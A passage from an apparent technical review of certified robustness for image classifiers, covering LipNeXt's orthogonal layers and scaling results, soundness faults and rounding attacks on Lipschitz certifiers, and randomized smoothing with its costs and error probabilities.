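Finally, LipNeXt uses Lookahead, an existing technique that averages the current weights with those from K steps earlier, once every K steps. Averaging two orthogonal matrices entry by entry generally does not give an orthogonal matrix. For instance, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the last K updates, returns to the old matrix and applies half of the sum. In the example, this gives an eighth of a turn. For larger matrices the result is only approximately the midpoint, because the order of rotations matters,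 but it is still orthogonal up to the truncation error.

Leaving out the correction at the end of each epoch lowered certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3% on CIFAR-10, and leaving out Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 0.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. These effects are about the size of the differences that Altstidl and colleagues attribute to random seeds and learning-rate schedules.

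*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer optimiser on language models. All three LipNeXt researchers also worked on this optimiser. It takes a straight step along the projected gradient, then multiplies the result by a polynomial that brings it almost exactly back to the surface. The polynomial always has degree four, because choosing the degree from the size of the step, as LipNeXt does, would make the GPU wait for the CPU at every update.

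They also found that forcing whole weight matrices to be orthogonal made language models clearly worse, partly because the constraint removes about half of a square matrix's free parameters. The same reduction applies to LipNeXt, whose one-billion-parameter network has 32 blocks with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices each. Those matrices have 1.07 billion entries, but only about 540 million can vary independently.

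### The block

The optimiser works on square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no similar update rule for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to pass information between positions in the image. Each block takes a feature map with C channels and computes

σ( M Rᵀ S( R(X + p) ) + b )

where R and M are orthogonal C × C matrices and the steps are as follows:

1. Add p, a learned number for each position, to all the channels there.
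2. Multiply the channel values at each position by R.
3. Apply the shift S. It moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right, and leaves the other three quarters in place. Values that leave the map on one side return on the opposite side.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes R.
5. Multiply by M and add b, a learned number for each channel.
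6. Apply the activation σ.

Adding p or b shifts all inputs by the same amount, so it does not change the distances between them. The other steps before the activation preserve length because they either multiply by an orthogonal matrix or rearrange values.

The rotation R lets a shift of a few channels affect all of them. Suppose there are two channels, R rotates them by 45 degrees, and S shifts the second one position to the right. An input with the value (1, 0) at one position and zeros elsewhere becomes (1, 1)/√2 after R. S then separates the two values, and Rᵀ turns them into (½, −½) at the original position and (½, ½) at the next. The signal has spread over two positions and both channels, and its Euclidean norm is still 1.

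Without the shift, Rᵀ would cancel R and the first four steps would only add p. A single block passes information only to neighbouring positions, but the range grows with depth, as in a stack of 3 × 3 convolutions.

Shifts have a longer history in ordinary networks. *When Shift Operation Meets Vision Transformer* (2022) traces them to work from 2017 that used a shift between two 1 × 1 convolutions (which mix channels at a single position) to approximate a larger convolution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *S²-MLP*, built a vision network that moved information between patches only by shifting. Shifts were attractive in both cases because they have no parameters and take little computation. They also preserve length, which is useful for certification.

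### The theorem behind the shift

Hu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem about convolutions that filter a single channel, move one pixel at a time and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It can then only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. The same limit applies to length-preserving versions of depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and are used in many efficient vision networks.

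The "if" half is clear, but the published proof of the "only if" half has a gap. It correctly shows that the squares of the kernel's entries must add up to 1 and that the entries themselves must add up to 1 or −1. It then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the squared sum of N numbers is at most N times the sum of their squares. This gives 1 ≤ N, which is true of every kernel. The proof then treats the two sides as equal, which would force N = 1, but they need not be equal.

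The statement is false for small feature maps. On a ring of three positions, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has three nonzero entries, and its convolution is orthogonal. The convolution maps (1, 0, 0) to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (0, 1, 0) to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both outputs have length 1, and their dot product is −2/9 + 4/9 − 2/9 = 0. The output for (0, 0, 1) also has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two. The four-pixel kernel from the earlier Fourier example, (0.947, 0.224, 0.053, −0.224), is another exception.

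A different argument proves the theorem for kernels that are small compared with the map. A linear transformation that preserves length also keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. Two images that each contain one bright pixel, s positions apart, are perpendicular. The convolution turns them into two copies of the kernel, s positions apart, so the products of the overlapping entries must add up to zero.

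Now suppose the kernel has at least two nonzero entries, and let s be the distance from the first to the last. The two copies then overlap only where the last nonzero entry of one meets the first nonzero entry of the other, so the sum is a single product of two nonzero numbers and cannot be zero. The kernel therefore has only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve length.

On a ring, the copies must not also overlap at their other ends. A ring of 2k − 1 positions is long enough to prevent this for a kernel with k entries. The kernel of three needs five positions, so the argument does not apply to it on a ring of three. In two dimensions, the same reasoning works with the first and last nonzero entries in reading order. A 3 × 3 kernel needs a map of only 5 × 5, far smaller than LiResNet's 16 × 16 maps. Unser and Ducotterd (2024) had already used this argument in *Parseval Convolution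 Operators and Neural Networks* to prove the result for grids without edges.

The theorem covers only one channel at a time, so it does not rule out other ways to mix positions without changing lengths. Unser and Ducotterd describe many orthogonal convolutions with small kernels that mix several channels. One of them rotates the channels, shifts them by different amounts and rotates them back, which is what LipNeXt does. Apart from the added offsets, the linear part of a LipNeXt block is therefore a convolution whose kernel covers a position and its four neighbours. BCOP builds its kernels from similar pieces. LipNeXt is "convolution-free" in the sense that it never stores or applies the kernel. With 4,096 channels, the block has 34 million weights, while a full 3 × 3 convolution would have 151 million.

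### Tests of the shift

Hu and colleagues varied the share of shifted channels in a network with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels. The next table shows the certified accuracies at 36/255.

| Channels shifted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| A quarter | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| All | 67.4% | 39.1% |

Without shifts, the blocks process each position separately, and the network combines positions only at the end. Shifting all channels was also worse than shifting a quarter of them. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting them all removes information about where things are in the image. But the learned numbers p still supply the position, so another explanation may be that, with every channel shifted, no part of the signal can pass through a block without moving.

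Earlier certified networks often filled the edge of the map with zeros, which discards the values that move off the other side and so reduces the norm of some signals. On CIFAR-10, zero padding did slightly better than wrapping around without p (72.4% against 72.1%), but worse with p (72.6% against 73.2%). Hu and colleagues conclude that zero padding had helped because the network could use the zeros to locate the edge. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, but all these gaps are below one percentage point.

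### The activation and the missing skip connection

The activation, β-Abs, replaces the first share β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. It preserves length because it only flips signs, and β controls how nonlinear the network is. With β = 0.5, it can do the same as MinMax, because the orthogonal matrices around it can learn the rotations needed to sort pairs of channels. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−√2, 2√2), taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (√2, 2√2), and rotating back gives (3, 1), the sorted pair.

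The choice of activation made little difference to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 72.7% with MinMax, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with the default β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at β = 1 to the block's inability to pass its input through unchanged.

That ability matters because the block has no skip connection to provide it. The gradient doesn't need a separate path either, since every matrix, shift and activation preserves its length. If M is the identity, the block returns most of its input unchanged, because three quarters of the rotated channels stay in place and the activation changes only negative values in the first 75% of channels.

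Preserving the gradient's length is probably not enough by itself to make depth useful, since BRO networks also preserved it and hardly improved with depth. More of the skip connection's benefit may therefore come from making the identity easy to reach. None of the LipNeXt ablations isolates this effect, for example by comparing different starting values for M.

### Pooling without a rectangular matrix

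LiResNet shrinks its final feature map with two layers with rectangular matrices, which LipNeXt's optimiser cannot train. LipNeXt instead takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions. A channel with the values 3 and 4 at two positions and zeros elsewhere becomes 5. By the triangle inequality, the norms of two vectors differ by at most the distance between them, so this step has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

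Pooling preserves the l2 norm of the whole feature map. Ordinary averaging over 256 positions would lose much more, because even after scaling by 16 to restore its Lipschitz constant to 1, it would output zero for a channel whose positive and negative values cancel. The l2 norm keeps the strength of such a channel but discards the signs and positions of its values, so the blocks have to extract any information about location before pooling.

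### Scaling in width and depth

Hu and colleagues tested scaling on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, using the EMMA loss. In the first comparison, they varied the number of channels and kept the number of blocks at 32.

| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
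| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the gain does not shrink over this range. If the trend continued, raising certified accuracy from 30% to 40% would take between five and six more doublings, to nearly 50 billion parameters.

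The second comparison kept the width at 2,048 and changed the depth.

| Blocks | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Successive doublings of depth added 2.3 points of certified accuracy, then 1.5, then 0.7, and then nothing. LipNeXt gains from depth for longer than the earlier orthogonal networks, but it also reaches a limit. The clean accuracy for 8 blocks may be a misprint, because certified accuracy is between 56% and 58% of clean accuracy in every other network in these experiments. That ratio would put the clean figure near 40%.

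In a third comparison, all the networks had about one billion parameters:

| Blocks | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

A depth of 32 was best, but the worst choice was only 1.4 points behind, so the total number of parameters matters more than the split between width and depth. The best depth may differ at other sizes.

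Hu and colleagues describe these gains as non-saturating, which fits the width results but not the depth results. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and by 0.9 points at 36/255. The amount of data also limits the gains. On CIFAR, further enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting, until Hu and colleagues added synthetic images.

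### Training time and precision

The next table gives the training time per ImageNet epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 32-bit |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | complex, 64 bits per value |
| LipNeXt, width 4,096 | 1 billion | 8.9 | 16-bit |
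| LipNeXt, width 5,792 | 2 billion | 17.8 | 16-bit |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet and takes 1.7 times as long per epoch. Hu and colleagues trained the larger LipNeXt on two machines and converted its epoch time to a single-machine equivalent.

Part of this advantage comes from the number format. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that current GPUs process very fast. LiResNet occasionally produced numbers too large for that format, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32 bits. They attribute the overflow to the power iteration and the product of layer norms in its loss. BRONet uses Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers, and common training frameworks do not support them at such low precision. The table does not show how much of the speed comes from the format rather than the architecture. Low precision also rounds the weights,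 so the matrices in the finished network are only approximately orthogonal.

The rest of LipNeXt's advantage comes from having only two matrices per block, whatever the image size, instead of one for each frequency, and from restoring their orthogonality once per update. With a width of 4,096, a 16 × 16 map and 256 images per GPU, the five extra multiplications per matrix would add about 10% to the work of the forward and backward passes. That share doubles when the width doubles and halves when the batch doubles.

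## Whether the guarantee survives computer arithmetic

The formula for the certified radius is proved for real numbers, but a deployed certifier is a program that rounds results, stops iterations early and may contain bugs. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as being able to establish robustness by computation on the deployed model, so the program must be correct as well as the theorem. A certifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that a perturbation within the stated radius can change. An error that makes the Lipschitz bound K too large loses certificates but leaves the certifier sound, while one that makes K too small inflates every radius and can make the certifier unsound.

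### Errors in a layer's norm

Power iteration errs in the unsafe direction because it approaches the true spectral norm from below. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, ran it on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The estimate was too low at every iteration. It took more than 2,000 iterations to match the norm to the limit of numerical precision, and up to 5,000 for some matrices.

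Power iteration converges most slowly when a layer's largest singular values are nearly equal, and a tight bound needs layers of this kind. Suppose a layer has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.99, and the starting vector is spread evenly over all the singular directions. After 100 rounds, the estimate of the largest singular value is still only 0.9905. With 20 such layers, the Lipschitz bound K is 17% too small and every certified radius is 21% too large.

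SOC layers truncate the series for exp(A), and twelve terms are enough only if A is small. If exp(A) rotates a plane by four radians, instead of the one radian in the earlier example, the twelve-term result stretches vectors by 0.6%. SOC therefore limits the size of A with a norm bound usually computed by power iteration. On one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Delattre and colleagues got 2.03 from that bound, which is below a separate estimate of the norm, 2.05.

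LOT's Newton steps can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues measured the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which is 1 for an orthogonal matrix. When the free weights started from standard random values instead of the identity, the ratio was still well above 1 after 50 steps, five times the recommended number.

Judging by the Newton formula, this failure is probably less serious than it sounds. If the singular values start at or below 1, each round turns a value s into s(3 − s²)/2, which never exceeds 1. Tiny values grow by only about half per round, so 0.001 becomes about 0.06 after ten rounds. In exact arithmetic, an unfinished LOT layer therefore shrinks some inputs, but its Lipschitz constant stays at or below 1. Rounding errors could still push a singular value above 1, and the condition number does not show whether this has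 happened.

BRO layers need no iteration, but they invert VᵀV, whose singular values are the squares of V's. If V's largest singular value is 1,000 times its smallest, the ratio for VᵀV is a million, and a 32-bit inverse may be wrong by several per cent. The Cholesky method, which Hu and colleagues recommend as numerically stable, starts from the same kind of product. BRONet adds the identity matrix to its free weights before applying the formula, which probably keeps V's singular values from differing this much.

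Padding also breaks exact orthogonality, but the guarantee still holds. Layers that use the Fourier transform preserve the norm of their input only if the image wraps around at its edges. LOT and BRO layers usually add a border of zeros, apply the wrap-around convolution and cut the border off. The cut discards any values that moved into the border, so it reduces the norm slightly and can never increase it. For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues keep the border and shrink the enlarged feature map later.

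### Small errors over many layers

A LipNeXt block multiplies its input by three orthogonal matrices (R, its transpose and M), so a 32-block network performs 96 successive multiplications. If each matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound for the network would be 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and every certified radius would shrink by about 9%. An image would then need a nominal radius of 0.155 to be certified at 36/255 (0.141). The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly and certifies 41.2% at that radius. If certified accuracy falls roughly evenly between radius 0 and 36/255, the correction would lower it by about one and a half percentage points at 36/255.

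The optimiser makes LipNeXt's matrices orthogonal again after every epoch, so training should contribute little of the error in the finished network. The number format matters more, because the training format, bfloat16, rounds each weight by up to 0.4%. If these rounding errors behave like random noise, a rounded orthogonal matrix has a norm of about 1.002, whatever its width. Over 96 multiplications, the bound on the total stretch would be 1.21. The true stretch would be smaller, since the errors in different layers are unlikely to line up, but a certificate has to use the bound. In 32-bit arithmetic this effect is negligible.

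Rounding also changes the scores. Suppose that every score the program computes, for any image in the ball, is within η of the exact score. The computed margin M can then overstate the exact margin by 2η, and the program can misjudge the perturbed image's margin by another 2η. The program's prediction is therefore guaranteed only if

M > √2 · K · ε + 4η

For scores of 0.60 and 0.35, K = 1 and η = 0.001, this lowers the certified radius from 0.177 to 0.174. The correction is small, but proving that a value of η holds for every image in the ball requires analyzing the arithmetic in each layer.

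### Faults in GloRo's code

Implementation bugs can undermine the robustness guarantee far more than rounding errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo.

One error was in the power iteration. After each round, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to prevent division by zero, then divided the vector by the sum. If a layer's weights are tiny, the constant is larger than the length. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the vector's length after one round is 10⁻¹⁰, so the division leaves it at 0.09 instead of 1. The code estimated this layer's norm about 6% too low. A constant added for the same reason also caused the error in the first published SLL accuracies.

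To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same, but the weights of one layer become tiny. GloRo's code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, about eleven times the usual 36/255. Among the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682 that the code had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius. Someone could use this method to publish a fragile network that appears to be robust.

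The code also mishandled ties. It should have left only the predicted class out of its list of rivals, but it left out every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the code certified the prediction at any radius, even though the image lay exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such images for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A tie between just the top two classes would have a similar effect if the other scores were much lower. Exact ties are rare in 32-bit arithmetic but more likely in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart.

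The remaining fault was due entirely to rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and so certified everything.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Rounding can also produce false certificates for ordinary weights and images. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked two-class linear classifiers. For these classifiers, the Lipschitz certificate equals the exact radius, which is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Their attack moves the image towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then searches thousands of neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the prediction.

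An attack on 45 linear classifiers, each trained to tell two MNIST digits apart, found false certificates for 44 of them, on up to 23% of test images. The size of each perturbation was computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may itself round down. When the size was instead measured by a guaranteed upper limit, the attack still worked against 11 classifiers, but on at most 0.16% of images. A solver-based verifier for an ordinarily trained neural network also wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 images attacked.

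Most of these errors are tiny. In one MNIST example, the radius was wrong in the thirteenth decimal place. But subtracting a small safety constant from every radius does not make the certificates sound, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths whose computed radius was off by as much as 1,000.

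They did not attack a deep network with a Lipschitz certificate, and the attack would probably succeed less often there. A linear classifier's certified radius reaches all the way to the decision boundary, so any overestimate of the radius includes real adversarial examples. A deep network's bound is usually loose enough that the boundary lies well beyond the certified radius, which makes a counterexample unlikely but does not make the proof valid.

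### Bounds from above

Gram iteration, the method of Delattre and colleagues, approaches a layer's norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this t times. It then takes the 2ᵗ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm includes every singular value, so the estimate is never below the largest one, and the repeated squaring makes the largest one dominate. For diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, the estimate is 2.236 before the first round, 2.031 after one round and 2.001 after two. Power iteration approaches the norm from below.

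On the random matrices, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 rounds. Orthogonal matrices are harder because no singular value dominates. For an orthogonal matrix of width 4,096, the estimate after 12 rounds is 1.001, which would add 10% to the bound over LipNeXt's 96 multiplications. After 16 rounds, the increase would be 0.6%.

For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply the method to each frequency's matrix. Bounding all the layers of a ResNet-152 took 0.26 seconds on one GPU, while an exact singular value decomposition took 725 seconds and gave the same bound for the network. The calculation assumes wrap-around edges. With zero padding, the bound still holds if computed for an image enlarged to include the padding, because the padded convolution is a wrap-around convolution on that larger image with part of the output cut off.

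Gram iteration in floating-point arithmetic can round down. Interval arithmetic prevents this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random linear classifiers this way, the success rate of their attack fell from as much as 50% to zero.

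### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a program against a formal statement of what it should do. They proved that if the program answers "certified", no input within the radius changes the network's prediction. The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It computes the layers' norms by Gram iteration, truncates the entries to 16 decimal places after each round to keep the fractions short, and adds a proven limit on the resulting error. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

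They trained dense ReLU networks with GloRo and compared the verified certifier with GloRo's own code.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, GloRo's code | Certified accuracy, verified | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

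Sound certification lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points, so the faults in GloRo's code hardly affected networks that nobody had tampered with. Once the bounds are computed, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues conclude that GloRo's code is good enough for training, but that safety-critical uses need a verified certifier after training.

The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, so the guarantee does not cover the error η in the scores. It is also slow for large networks. If its running time grows with the cube of the matrix width, the 64 matrices of a one-billion-parameter LipNeXt would take roughly four months on the same laptop. Tobler and colleagues suggest speeding it up by replacing the exact fractions with interval arithmetic.

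### What the ImageNet results rely on

LiResNet's ImageNet certificates are sound only if the power iteration that Hu and colleagues run on its merged kernels has converged closely enough. BRONet depends less on power iteration, but in its ImageNet version the first convolution and six other layers still have penalised norms instead of orthogonal weights.

Lai and colleagues tested smaller BRONets with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, accuracy under attack was 76.1% and certified accuracy was 69.9%. At 108/255, they were 62.6% and 40.4%. Lai and colleagues take this as evidence that the certificates are correct, but the gaps are wide enough that K could be noticeably too small without the attacks revealing it.

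LipNeXt comes closest to checking its norms exactly, because it computes a singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch. The main text of the paper by Hu and colleagues does not give the number format used for certification, which by the estimate above could matter more than any drift in training. None of the three ImageNet projects appears to have used interval arithmetic, verified code or upper bounds on the norms. It would be easy to compute the singular values of LipNeXt's matrices after rounding them for use, and to multiply those values into K. Bounding the rounding error in the scores of a billion-parameter network would be much harder.

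## Randomized smoothing and other ways to certify

A Lipschitz certificate depends on a bound calculated through every layer of the network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by classifying many copies of the input with random noise added and taking the most common prediction. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the largest radius that can be certified from these predictions.

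### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. It makes noisy copies of an image by adding to each pixel value a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy.

For a neural network, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them by sampling:

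1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent class, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of A. The procedure sets the limit too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, return A and the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label A. The lower limit p is then about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.26 and the certified radius is 0.63.

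If the base classifier has a straight decision boundary at distance D from the image, a share Φ(D/σ) of the noisy copies falls on the image's side of it. Moving the image towards the boundary by less than D leaves more than half of the copies on that side, so the vote does not change. Setting p equal to Φ(D/σ) and solving for D gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, meaning that no other base classifier with the same share of votes can lose its majority after a smaller move. The formula also gives the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

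The number of copies limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, even if the prediction is stable much further out. Certifying larger radii therefore takes more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the networks of Cohen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 67% and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were certified at a radius of 3.

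The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 image has an l2 norm of about 194, while the largest certifiable radius is about 1.9. Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

### The link to Lipschitz functions

A smoothed classifier is itself a Lipschitz function after a change of scale. Let p_A(x) be the exact probability that f assigns class A to a noisy copy of x. Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used this view to give another proof of the radius formula. The function

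Φ⁻¹(p_A(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever f is. With two classes, the decision changes where p_A is ½ and the rescaled score is 0. Dividing the score by its Lipschitz bound gives σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), the same rule as for a two-class Lipschitz network.

With more classes, let B be the runner-up. Each class has its own score with a bound of K = 1/σ, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2K:

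(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The divisor is the cruder 2K rather than √2 · K because the bound applies to each score separately. In practice, the program replaces p_B with its upper bound, 1 − p, which reduces this formula to the simpler one.

Salman and colleagues also show that the unscaled probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/σ. Because a probability can exceed ½ by at most ½, dividing that margin by the constant could never certify a radius above about 0.63σ. The rescaled score has no upper limit, so it does not impose this cap on the radius.

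Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing both certify robustness by dividing a margin by a Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz network keeps this bound small by constraining every layer, and it computes its scores in one forward pass. Smoothing can only estimate its scores, but it gets its bound from the noise, so the base classifier can use attention, layer normalisation or anything else that has no useful Lipschitz bound.

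### Removing the noise before classifying

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, which led to denoised smoothing, where one network removes the noise and another classifies the cleaned image. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths, so the method only has to select the strength that matches σ. For ImageNet, the paper combines a published diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a published classifier with 305 million, without training either further.

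They ran the diffusion model once per noisy copy. Image generators usually run it many times, but each step adds new noise, and the model may invent details that belong to another class. In their examples, a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful images.

In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a way to benefit from several steps. They cleaned each noisy copy 40 times, with ten steps each time, and chose its label by a vote over the 40 results. This raised certified accuracy but took 400 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

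Another improvement is to choose the noise level σ separately for each image. The usual proof assumes the same σ everywhere, but Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ only has to be constant inside the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier predicts the best σ for the image and certifies a radius within which that prediction does not change. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the main classifier's certified radius, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up. The method takes about 60% more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing. Sun et al. report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

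### What a certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 on one GPU. At that speed, the 500 images they tested take 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take 64 days. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images and reduced the number of noisy copies to 10,000 per image.

A Lipschitz network needs one forward pass to certify an image. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt would process the validation set in 42 seconds at its training speed on eight H100 GPUs, and certification should be faster because it needs no backward pass.

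Small test samples also make smoothing methods harder to compare. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points when measured on 500 images, and 3.2 points on the 250 images used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Differences of a few points between papers may therefore be due to chance.

Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction in 0.15 seconds and an accuracy of 65%. The program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. The program then often abstains, although the exact smoothed classifier would still give the same class.

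*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up in certification. The approximation introduces an error that a strict guarantee would have to bound.

### Whether a 0.1% error probability matters

With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Hu and colleagues argue in the LipNeXt paper that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing this chance of error takes many more noisy copies of the input.

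False certificates hardly affect reported accuracies. Cohen and colleagues derived a formula that corrects for them. For a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, it gives a true certified accuracy on those images of at least 48.0%, with 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty than false certificates do.

In a deployed system, the error could matter more. Among a million certificates, up to about 1,000 could be false on average. If the system draws new noise for every request, an attacker could also resubmit the same image until the system issues a false certificate.

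The error probability α can be made much smaller with little loss in certified radius. In the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. For a unanimous vote, the radius falls more, from 1.91 to 1.82, but doubling the number of copies restores it. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

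Deterministic certificates can also be wrong because of rounding or programming errors, and nobody has estimated how likely that is. Smoothing has a known probability of error, which more computation can reduce. The number of forward passes smoothing needs is therefore a stronger objection to it than its 0.1% chance of error.

### CIFAR-10 at the same radii

The *Recipe* paper by Hu and colleagues compares its deterministic network, a LiResNet with extra dense layers, to smoothing at matched radii. The last column adds a smoothing model that Carlini and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10.

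| Radius | Deterministic network | Denoised smoothing, pretrained classifier | Denoised smoothing, CIFAR-10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.5% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 52.2% | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| 0.75 | 41.7% | 48.7% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 35.1% | 35.5% | 36.4% |

At a radius of 1, the deterministic network and smoothing with the pretrained classifier have nearly the same certified accuracy, but smoothing has higher clean accuracy (81.5% versus 68.1%). Some smoothing methods that specially train their base classifier reach higher certified accuracy at this radius, up to 39.8%.

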